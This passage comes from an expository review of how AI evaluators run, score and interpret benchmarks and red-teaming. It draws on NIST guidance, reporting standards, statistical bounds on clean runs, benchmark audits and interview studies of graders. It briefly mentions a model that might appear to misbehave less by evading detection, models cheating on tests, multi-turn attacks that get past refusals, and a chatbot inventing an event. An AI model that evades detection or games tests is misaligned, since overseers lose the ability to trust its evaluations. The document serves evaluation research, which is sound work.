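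Goldfarb and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that important tasks in fields such as healthcare diagnosis and intelligence analysis arguably meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Shanteau, however, put intelligence analysts among the experts who perform poorly. They may disagree because they judge whole professions rather than separate tasks. Kahneman and Klein stress that a professional can have real skill in some parts of a job and none in others, so an evaluator's skill at grading transcripts doesn't by itself make their judgements about AI use in a hospital reliable.

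All of this is harder because companies release new models every few months. Cues that an evaluator learned on one model may be useless on the next, or even mean the opposite. If a future model appears to misbehave less only because it has learned to evade detection, as METR feared, an evaluator trained to treat fewer incidents as good news will be worse off than a beginner.

Fixed rules also go out of date as models change. A scoring threshold that separated safe from unsafe models last year may no longer do so, and a list of known exploits won't contain new ones. Anyone can see when an organisation last revised its rules, whereas an expert may not notice that a habit is out of date, but an expert who does notice can adapt the same day. Neither documents nor apprenticeship will give evaluators much basis for judging new models unless some regularities persist from one generation to the next.

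### Predictions that evidence could check

If evaluators rely on tacit knowledge, separate groups should get different results from the same instructions, even when all of them are competent. The effect of rewriting the instructions would then show which kind of knowledge is involved. If it is relational, the gap should close permanently once someone notices it and adds a sentence, as with the laser's capacitor. If it is collective, longer instructions should help with the cases that prompted the additions but do little for the next unfamiliar one, while visits between groups should help with both. Meehl's followers would expect the disagreement to come mainly from steps that the instructions leave to discretion, and to shrink as calculation replaces discretion.

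The two traditions also disagree about what happens when someone turns an expert's criteria into a rubric. Polanyi would expect the rubric to lose something, so that a system trained on the expert's verdicts would predict new verdicts better than one that had only the rubric. Researchers have begun to measure this gap. Meehl would ask whether the expert or the rubric is right more often. A rubric that disagrees with its author in 15% of cases might still be more accurate than the author, if the author was tired or distracted in most of those cases. Researchers can check this only when they know the right answer independently of the expert, for example because they planted an exploit.

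If Kahneman and Klein are right, years of practice should improve evaluators' grading, provided they find out about their mistakes, but should do little for their extrapolation. A strong believer in apprenticeship would expect experienced evaluators to be better at both. Grove and Meehl's results suggest, more pessimistically, that experience may add confidence without making either much more accurate. Comparing novices and veterans on the same cases, with known answers, would help decide between these views. Randomly assigning newcomers to a protocol, supervised practice or both would be a stronger test, and researchers in other professions have run broadly similar trials.

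A new generation of models offers a way to test whether experience teaches evaluators where their knowledge ends. When models start to behave in unfamiliar ways, experienced evaluators and fixed protocols should both lose accuracy. If experienced evaluators can sense the limits of their knowledge, they should at least become less confident on the cases they get wrong. If their confidence stays the same, they would have done better to follow a rule that required them to stop and check.

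## What protocols, handbooks and benchmark documentation contain and leave out

If evaluators lack what Collins called relational knowledge, someone can add it to their instructions. Governments, companies and researchers have published many instructions for evaluators since 2024. These documents explain in detail how to run and score tests. Most ask evaluators to disclose the reasoning behind their interpretations, but give little guidance on how to interpret results and even less on how to extrapolate from them.

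### Running and scoring

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

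Some of the network's advice is precise. Evaluators often try several prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, and if they tune these on the same questions they use for the final result, the score will be too high. The network advises them to set aside two to five questions for exploration, use 70–80% for tuning, and keep 20–30% for the final result. It adds that the split is decided on "a case-by-case basis", and a footnote calls the percentages a rule of thumb because the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

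The footnote matters a good deal in practice because scoring on fewer questions gives a less precise result. Suppose an evaluator tunes on 75 of a benchmark's 100 questions and keeps 25 for the final run. If the model gets about 70% of those 25 right, the 95% interval runs from roughly 52% to 88%, compared with 61% to 79% with all 100. The evaluator has avoided an inflated score but may no longer be able to tell two models apart. An experienced evaluator would probably tune on fewer questions, but the guide doesn't specify how many.

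For scoring, the International Network wants evaluators to apply the same criteria and graders to every model, and to check a judge model's verdicts against human verdicts on a representative sample. It also wants them to keep full logs and read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. A newcomer could follow most of this without a mentor. The network is less definite about whether every model should get the same prompts, saying that this "depends on the goals of the evaluation". It also does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should take first.

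Benchmark developers have often left basic information out of their documentation. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Sixteen were for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and eight were for other AI systems. Quality varied widely. Most developers did not report whether differences in results were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to replicate. The team published a checklist and set up a website to score new benchmarks and correct old scores.

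Developers could fix those omissions with a script or a few sentences. But Reuel and colleagues had left out questions that were harder to codify. They scored only criteria that they and their interviewees agreed on, and excluded any that depended on context or that an outsider could not easily check, such as whether a developer could raise a model's score without improving the ability tested. A benchmark could therefore score very well and still be a poor choice for a particular decision.

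### Reporting and interpretation

The International Network states that "interpretation of results is also not in scope" for its guide. The guide does ask evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, which limits the claims they can make afterwards. The NIST draft includes a practice on making qualified claims, but it leaves some important choices to evaluators. For example, it says that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", but evaluators have to decide whether theirs is a high-stakes risk assessment. That choice matters because the same model can look safe on average and dangerous at its worst.

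*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), deals with interpretation more directly. It lists 28 things that a developer should disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and a reader can grade a report on each one as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. To help independent readers reach similar grades, the team had five people score two real reports with a near-final version, then clarified the wording. Reuel's team had likewise checked its criteria by having three authors score the same benchmark separately. Both teams found problems in their instructions by applying them to cases, which is how supporters of supervised experience think evaluators should learn.

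Five of STREAM's criteria concern interpretation. A developer should connect its overall conclusion to the evidence, state what would prove that conclusion wrong, and predict how models will perform in the near future. It should also disclose how long it allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them. These criteria help outsiders challenge a conclusion, but they don't include guidance on reaching a good one. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply even if its risk assessment is badly flawed. They also don't prescribe how to summarise the scores, writing that "we defer to evaluators to determine what the most appropriate summary statistic is".

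STREAM comes closest to teaching interpretation in its worked examples. In one, a fictional developer gives a model a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which science and engineering undergraduates score 60%. The developer decides in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of that skill and would call for further tests. The developer also notes that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most misuse would probably not involve.

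The example shows evaluators that failing an easy test can rule out a capability, even though passing it doesn't establish that the model has the capability. Readers could apply this reasoning to hacking or fraud without help, but they can't learn from the example whether their own test is easy in the relevant sense. A model may fail simple questions because of an odd answer format or because it refuses to answer, in which case a low score doesn't rule out the capability.

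### Context and deployment

Red-teaming handbooks cover deployments in more detail, because red teams usually attack a whole product. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, divides the work into testing the model, the application built on it, the infrastructure that supports it and the system's behaviour in use. Its checklists help teams avoid missing a component. How serious a finding is still depends on the organisation's tolerance for risk.

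*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from the work of Microsoft's red team. It advises testers to start with what the system can do and where people will use it, since the same flaw may be harmless in a creative writing assistant and serious in a tool that summarises medical records. The team uses software to generate attacks and score responses, but considers people essential for judging specialised content, cultural differences and a chatbot's effect on a distressed user. The paper conveys much of this through five case studies, which resemble what a new colleague would hear from the team, although readers can't ask about a case of their own.

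For benchmark testing, the International Network advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use "as far as is practical". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST for more specific advice. It points out that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose both succeed 70% of the time, but one always fails on the same tasks while the other fails on different tasks each run. A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, but it couldn't do this with the second. The comment recommends running each task several times. It also recommends that claims distinguish between deployments where a person checks the work and those where the agent acts alone, because 90% accuracy might be acceptable with a person checking but inadequate without one.

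The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers used few benchmarks and describe these findings as preliminary. Their advice is easy to write down, so its absence from the draft doesn't show that evaluators must learn it from a mentor. Even with the advice in writing, an evaluator would still have to decide whether one agent's occasional wrong refund is more serious than another's frequent formatting errors.

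In a separate report on statistics, NIST shows how to extrapolate from a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions to its accuracy on the larger population of questions they represent. NIST analysed results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how much scores vary between questions as well as between AI models. An evaluator can use this method to predict performance on more questions of the same kind, but not to establish whether a hospital's requests are of that kind.

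NIST's other recent work mostly encourages organisations to collect new evidence instead of extrapolating. In August 2026 it released a draft four-stage method for building customised tests, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with "one-size-fits-all tests". A March report from NIST (2026) says monitoring after deployment is necessary to confirm that a system works as expected, but calls best practices for it "nascent". Collecting new evidence is sensible when a company can run a small pilot and stop it if something goes wrong. It helps less with an irreversible decision, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download.

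### Calculating what a clean result can prove

Some interpretation can be reduced to a formula. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the limit of what a red-team result can support is "calculable rather than merely a matter of judgment". Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, compares two hypotheses about a model. Under H₁, the elevated-risk hypothesis, it produces a harmful output with probability p on each trial. Under H₀, the acceptable-risk hypothesis, the probability is a fraction r of that. The evidence from a result x is its likelihood ratio:

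Λ(x) = P(x | H₁) / P(x | H₀)

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds, so a value below 1 is evidence of acceptable risk. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result could shift the odds under a given testing budget. For evidence of acceptable risk, measured in bits, this is

Ceiling = max |log₂ Λ(x)|, over all results x with Λ(x) ≤ 1

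On a benchmark, the most reassuring result is a clean run, with no harmful outputs in n independent trials. Its probability is (1 − p)ⁿ under H₁ and (1 − rp)ⁿ under H₀, so

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to any of them. If the elevated harm rate (H₁) is 1% and the baseline rate (H₀) is 0.5%, this clean run has a likelihood ratio, Λ₀, of about 0.073, which divides the odds of elevated risk by almost 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77 and the same clean run is almost no evidence. Relabelling or aggregating the scores afterwards can't make a clean run stronger evidence, because that adds no information about the model.

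One can also use the formula to plan a test. To multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ, such as 0.1, an evaluator needs approximately

n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

clean trials. The table gives Kaur's exact figures for r = 0.5. The first row uses a simpler standard, which requires only that (1 − p)ⁿ is below 5%.

| What a clean run should establish | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
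| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 trials | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of elevated risk fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds of elevated risk fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur compared the sizes of eight evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so a run on any of them with no harmful outputs would meet the 5% standard for harms that occur 1% of the time. None has the 2,995 prompts needed for harms that occur 0.1% of the time; the largest has 2,100. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would complete AdvBench without a harmful output about 59% of the time.

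Comparing two models takes even more data. A suite would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites each had a 15% to 59% chance. These figures depend only on the suites' sizes and on harm rates that Kaur assumed. One of the suites, XSTest, measures whether models refuse safe requests, and another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows only whether the suites are large enough.

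Suppose a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that satisfies (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is about 1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. Evaluators can learn this simple calculation without an apprenticeship, and including it in a handbook would prevent a common mistake in interpreting results with no failures.

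### What people still have to decide

An evaluator who uses this bound must first decide whether the trials were independent. Developers often build families of prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. If each family has m prompts whose results have correlation ρ, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 3.4%. Someone still has to decide which prompts belong to the same family, which is difficult because two prompts that look quite different may exploit the same weakness.

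Trials are even harder to keep independent in manual red-teaming. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the last response, has run only one trial. For a second trial, someone would have to start again without knowing what the first attempt found. Kaur thinks counting each probe as a trial is the most likely way to misuse the framework in the evaluator's favour.

Evaluators also have to choose the right unit to count. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but published only the number of prompts affected. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so the share of responses that were harmful is more relevant, but readers can't calculate that share from the report.

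For red-teaming, Kaur replaces p and rp with the chances that the procedure finds harm in a model that poses elevated risk and in one that doesn't. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against elevated-risk models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, one failed campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, which cuts the odds of elevated risk to a ninth. If it instead succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, a failed campaign gives only about 0.58 bits. To estimate these rates, evaluators need reference models already known to be risky or acceptable, and identifying an acceptable one requires much the same judgement that the formula was supposed to replace.

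The required strength of evidence also depends on people's values and prior beliefs. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds of elevated risk are O₀, Kaur's rule is

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

With L = 100 and even odds, τ is 0.01, which requires 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1%. An evaluator who started with odds of one to ten would need only 458. After 600 clean trials, the second evaluator would approve the release and the first would not, although both had followed the formula correctly.

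The hardest question is whether the tests resemble the deployment. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, which shows that they don't represent ordinary use. They may still represent deliberate attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

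Kaur also shows that, without assuming a link between the tests and the deployment, evaluators can't put an upper limit on the failure rate in use from a run with no failures. All the failures could come from a kind of request that users make constantly but the tests almost never include. The 1% bound from 300 trials therefore applies to requests like the ones tested. Kaur has made a substantial part of interpretation calculable, but extrapolating requires knowing both the tests and the deployment well enough to defend the link between them.

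### What people found by examining single cases

Comparing benchmark documentation with later audits is one way to check how well it prepares readers. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI and the developers of the original SWE-bench created it in 2024 because many of the original tasks were unfair. Three software developers rated each of 1,699 tasks for defects, including tests that would reject a valid repair, and OpenAI dropped every task that any of them found seriously flawed. OpenAI published the rating instructions and warned that models might have seen the public code in training.

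In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). About 36% of the audited problems had tests that required specific implementation details, and about 19% had tests for features that the bug report didn't mention. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured progress in coding at the frontier.

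The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed to solve, where one would expect more flawed tests. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. These could have lowered the score of a model that wrote a valid repair every time by up to 16 percentage points. A model that had memorised the official repairs could still have passed them.

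The people who screened the tasks in 2024 had a written instruction to look for this defect, but to find it they had to imagine valid repairs that the tests would reject. By 2026, the auditors could start with the problems that strong models kept failing and look for the reason. That probably explains much of the difference, and rewording the instruction would not have given the 2024 screeners the same evidence.

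OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its developers had already added to each task a list of requirements and the names of functions that the tests rely on. Despite these additions, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

General guides cover some of this. The International Network tells evaluators to inspect test items where possible and to read the transcripts of failed runs, which is a good way to find such flaws. But its list of common problems includes models that cheat on tests, not tests that reject correct answers. The Princeton University researchers had asked NIST in March to warn evaluators about grading errors. In a customer service benchmark, wrong answer keys had made agents look overconfident when they were right. When the researchers excluded the known errors, the agents' measured ability to predict their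 own failures improved in almost every case. With a one-sentence warning, newcomers would know to look for such errors, but to recognise one in unfamiliar code they would need to know several ways to repair the bug.

The written guidance for ARC-AGI-3 already covered this problem. The benchmark puts a model in game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the goal itself. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it can draw on at each step. The foundation uses the score from its standard harness to compare models from different companies.

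Two months earlier, the International Network had explained that evaluators should standardise prompts and settings for some purposes and adapt them to the model for others. Both scores are legitimate by that principle, and anyone who had read the guide would know to ask which harness produced a score. The foundation ran both harnesses and published both results, so readers could see the gap without studying a transcript.

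A company considering Astra will find it harder to decide which score to use. The 99.9% score comes from a setup closer to its own if it would run the model with OpenAI's context features. If it has built its own harness, the 62.7% score may be a better guide, though that may be too high if its harness is worse than the foundation's. Neither score shows how well Astra would handle the company's actual work, which probably doesn't involve playing unfamiliar games.

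## What interviews and observation show about evaluators at work

A company choosing between Astra's two scores has to rely on somebody's judgement. Researchers have studied how people form such judgements by interviewing those who build or use evaluations, which gives some evidence about interpretation and extrapolation. They have also watched people grade outputs, a smaller task that fits into an hour-long video call. None of the researchers checked a judgement against what later happened in a deployment, so their evidence can help explain how people reach their judgements but can't establish whether those judgements are correct or would be on unfamiliar cases.

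### People who use benchmarks

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues held Zoom interviews about benchmarks with 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy, and they included a nurse and a venture capitalist. The team, which overlaps with the one behind BetterBench, sorted 521 passages from the transcripts into themes.

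All the participants used benchmarks to compare models, but few thought a score could show whether a model was good enough for a particular use. In research, the comparison was often enough. One participant said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People working on products and policy also had to decide whether the better model was good enough, and most relied on other evidence for that. A software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. A research scientist at another company said he got "very nervous" when colleagues called a model ready to launch based on benchmark scores.

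Low scores carried more weight than high ones. A poor result could stop work on a model, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow". A good result seldom qualified a model for release. This difference resembles the reasoning in STREAM's worked example, where failing an easy test is stronger evidence than passing it.

Benchmarks evidently do settle some decisions. In the team's own tallies, ten passages describe a decision that someone based directly on a benchmark result, 14 describe a result that influenced a decision, and two describe a result that made no difference. The tallies count passages rather than people, and they don't separate research from product work.

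One AI engineer gave an example of why benchmark scores are hard to interpret. Suppose several models score between 70% and 80% on a benchmark of legal tasks. A firm might rely on them now or wait until they reach 95% or 99%. If people score only 60% on the same tasks, the models are already doing very well. The firm can't tell from the benchmark score alone whether to compare the models with people or with a higher target.

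Many participants built their own tests. The research scientist who worried about launches needed one because his company had its own definition of safety. A PhD student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice questions did not predict well how models perform in a clinic. At another company, the chief technology officer had staff inspect outputs by hand because the improvements were too subtle for an automatic test to detect.

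Speech recognition was an exception. Its usual measure is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. This is close to what users care about, so evaluators have less to extrapolate when they use test results to predict performance in deployment.

Hardy and colleagues mainly asked how people choose and use benchmarks, so their interviews contain only incidental evidence of how participants learned to judge results. Some learned when a score fell unexpectedly and their coworkers looked for the cause, sometimes finding a mistake in the model's development. A policy researcher gave subject experts a system in which they could change a grading rubric and see how the grades changed. Both gave people the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition. This feedback helps people build and grade tests, but it doesn't show whether a decision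 to launch was right.

Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have described their work as more careful than it is. They also note that few participants had decided against using benchmarks and that most were men. They recruited partly through professional contacts and social media posts, and people who volunteer to discuss the value of benchmarks may hold stronger views than their colleagues.

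### People who make red-teaming datasets

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people in eight countries who work with red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts for provoking harmful outputs. The team identified 107 people with suitable experience and invited 76 of them. Of the 22 interviewed, twelve had created a dataset and ten had reused one. The interviews are evidence about how people choose test cases and grade outputs, both of which limit what anyone can conclude from the results.

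Twenty of the 22 participants treated red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. They wanted to find many different successful attacks efficiently, so they measured attack success rates and how much of the space they had covered. The other two treated it as detecting bad content, as in earlier work on hate speech, and compared outputs with labels fixed in advance. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this difference to the participants' academic training. Training can't be the whole explanation, because 14 participants gave language models or language processing as their expertise, yet only two took the approach that the team associates with that field.

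People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm too. One relied on a classifier of offensive dialogue and so adopted its notion of toxicity. Another picked mostly prompts about illegal acts because he thought these more serious than fake news about celebrities. Few questioned the inherited categories, although one participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with the labels. In these cases, judgements passed from one group to another through written material, but a list of harmful prompts seldom includes the reasons behind it, so later users can't easily tell where it stops applying.

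Participants found some outputs hard to grade even when they had categories to use. If a model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional ones that wouldn't work, a grader can fail it for engaging with the request or pass it because the answer is useless. One researcher working abroad was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law there differed from his home country's.

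According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, these ideas of risk led participants to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts, although a model that refuses an explicit request may comply when someone hides their intention over several turns. Participants seldom asked whom an output would harm, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts outside computer science. The absence of harmful outputs on a dataset built this way is weak evidence of how a model would behave in long conversations with a teenager.

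The team judged that participants had overlooked things, but some participants had reasons for leaving them out. One had reused an established dataset because it allowed a fair comparison with earlier work. That is sensible for comparing methods of attack, but it becomes a problem when someone else uses the results to decide whether a product is safe.

Few of the participants had much experience. Six had red-teamed language models for about two years, seven for one year, and many for only a few months. Fifteen were PhD students and presumably had academic supervisors, but the interviews focused on datasets rather than on who had corrected whose judgements. Because the field is so young, a newcomer may struggle to find anyone who has judged many more cases than they have.

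Only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part, so the interviews are mostly evidence about academic practice. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly because companies keep their red-teaming confidential and academics usually keep theirs confidential until they publish. The team based its questions on each participant's published datasets and papers to make participants' memories more reliable. This probably helped with facts, but people may defend choices they have already published. The team also recognises that observation could reveal tacit parts of the work. Interviewers will miss any knowledge that evaluators can't put into words.

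### Watching developers grade outputs

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers think aloud while grading outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model long out of date. The model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence.

The developers used EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria for the user to edit. The user grades some outputs as good or bad while GPT-4 writes several automatic checks for each criterion. EvalGen then selects the checks that best match the user's grades. Each developer had up to 40 minutes with the tool.

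The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria only by grading. Two of them graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of these two said that grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. A developer who had started with criteria regretted it and thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Another said of the criteria, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

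Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes criteria drift and observed two forms of it. Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

Two developers, for instance, required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, such as "Nike" rather than "shoes". At first they failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass an output if most of its entities were proper nouns. Such a change can greatly affect the pass rate, as in this invented set of outputs with three entities each.

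| Proper nouns in the output | Share of outputs | Verdict if all must be proper nouns | Verdict if most must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 40% | Pass | Pass |
| Two of three | 40% | Fail | Pass |
| One or none | 20% | Fail | Fail |

The pass rate doubles from 40% to 80% although the model hasn't changed. If a grader relaxed the criterion halfway through the set and didn't regrade the earlier outputs, the pass rate would be about 60%, which is wrong under either reading of the criterion. To interpret the figure, an evaluator would have to know which reading the grader used and when.

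Developers could also share a criterion but apply it differently, like Wittgenstein's teacher and pupil, and the difference emerged only in a particular case. All the developers had a criterion against entities with hashtags. One thought that if a tweet contained #Nike, the model should leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted the model to list Nike without the hashtag symbol. Both got the same automatic check, a search for the symbol, which matched the second developer's grades but not the first's.

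Consistent grades could be misleading too. One developer twice gave an output a bad grade only to match earlier grades, without believing it was bad. A supervisor who measured only consistency would have approved of these grades.

Before the user study, the team had measured how closely EvalGen's checks matched human grades. Coverage, C, is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail. The false failure rate, F, is the share of good outputs that they fail by mistake. The measure of alignment combines the two:

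alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

Alignment equals 1 only if the checks catch every bad output and fail no good one. Two of the researchers graded 100 product descriptions written by a model, and the team chose the criteria. Given 16 of those grades, EvalGen produced checks that caught roughly 36 of the 49 bad descriptions (C = 0.73) and wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones (F = 0.39), so alignment was about 0.66. On information extracted from 84 medical conversations, EvalGen's checks caught only about nine of 27 bad outputs. Much of the gap between the checks and the grades probably came from GPT-4 writing poor checks. Some may have come from standards that the researchers used while grading but had not included in the criteria.

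Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the developers' criteria. The developers were adapting their standards to the model's behaviour, and a new model or prompt would change that behaviour again. They compare the developers to teachers who revise a rubric as they mark and to courts whose standards are never final because new cases keep arriving.

That may be too pessimistic, because most of the developers were grading an assigned task with no customer or product in mind. Someone building an index of brand names would know before seeing any outputs whether one stray common noun matters. Some of the drift may have come from grading without a definite purpose, in which case a written description of the intended use would reduce it.

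Criteria drift suggests that anyone who writes a rubric should look at outputs first. The people who use the rubric may not all need to do the same, since the rubric's author could write down what the outputs showed. The hashtag example suggests that users also need to see some graded cases, but a handbook could include those. None of the nine developers was learning from a mentor, so the study can't show what a mentor would have added.

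The developers had also volunteered in response to a Twitter post about the problem of validating automatic graders, so they may have been unusually alert to it. An agent's transcript is much longer than a list of three names and can go wrong in more ways, so criteria drift is probably at least as common when people grade transcripts, but this study didn't test that.

### Learning or getting used to mistakes

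A grader who relaxes a criterion after seeing some outputs may have learned something about the task or may have got used to the model's mistakes. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compare the second to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its training data so closely that it performs poorly on new data.

The participants were five dietitians with an average of 12 years of experience, five mathematics teachers with an average of eight, and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant worked through three scenarios, such as a request for breakfast advice or for a hint on an algebra problem. For each scenario, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then about 15 minutes reading three models' answers and revising or adding to the criteria.

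The professionals could write many criteria before they saw any answers. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre, and teachers specified which solution strategies a hint should mention. After reading the answers, they paid more attention to presentation. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before reading, but an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Their average number of criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, possibly because they felt they had already covered the point.

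Some of the additions look like learning. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which the researchers describe as potentially harmful, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both. She knew enough to object to these diets but may not have expected a model to suggest them. Other additions might be overfitting. After reading an answer that began by telling the user that a food was a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should make this clear right away. That could be good advice for every answer, or she may just have liked it in one of the three she had read.

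Professionals, lay people and the five language models that did the same exercise all shifted their criteria towards features in the answers. Their agreement is weak evidence that the criteria are right, because they had all read the same three answers.

The study's design makes it hard to say how much reading the answers changed participants' criteria. Every participant wrote criteria before reading the answers, and no comparison group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking about the prompt alone, so participants might have thought of some of the new criteria anyway. Szymanski and colleagues also didn't test whether the earlier or the later criteria led to more reliable grades.

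They recommend a staged workflow. Experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if resources allow, later return to check slowly for errors and omissions. Lay users add criteria about clarity while testing the product, and a language model drafts basic checks that an output meets the prompt's requirements. The team hasn't tried this workflow.

This conflicts somewhat with the advice of the developer who wanted everyone to see 20 examples first. But a dietitian has professional standards that exposure to a model's answers could distort. Most of the developers had no settled standard for extracting names from tweets, so looking first was less risky for them. Evaluators who judge a model's behaviour in a hospital may need both approaches, with clinicians writing down in advance what safe care requires and then studying transcripts for failures they hadn't imagined.

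Researchers could distinguish learning from overfitting by holding some outputs back. Graders would write criteria, revise them after reading one batch, and then apply both versions to a second batch containing known faults. If the revised criteria caught more of these faults without failing more good outputs, the graders would have learned something useful, whereas improvement only on the first batch would indicate overfitting. Taking the second batch from a different model or deployment would also test whether the criteria transfer.

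The first batch would have to be fairly large. If a fault occurs in 5% of outputs, a grader who reads three independent outputs has an 86% chance of missing it, and would have to read 59 to get that chance below 5%. The two to five questions that the International Network sets aside for exploration would be far too few.

### Practice without correction

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three evaluators from their research team grade chatbots' answers in three rounds in separate months. In the first round, the evaluators used five-point scales for many criteria to grade answers to ten prompts about real events. The second round had seven everyday problems and added questions about the evaluators' satisfaction. In the third, the evaluators reported errors in answers to six prompts designed to mislead, some about things that don't exist.

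One of the chatbots, Google's Gemini, described a summit on AI and democracy that had never taken place. It listed the summit's outcomes and cited credible sources about related topics. A grader who checks only whether the sources are credible would pass this answer. To catch the error, the grader has to check whether any of them mentions the summit.

The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and groundedness (whether evidence supports an answer). In the first round, their explanations sometimes contradicted their scores. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers because they were well constructed.

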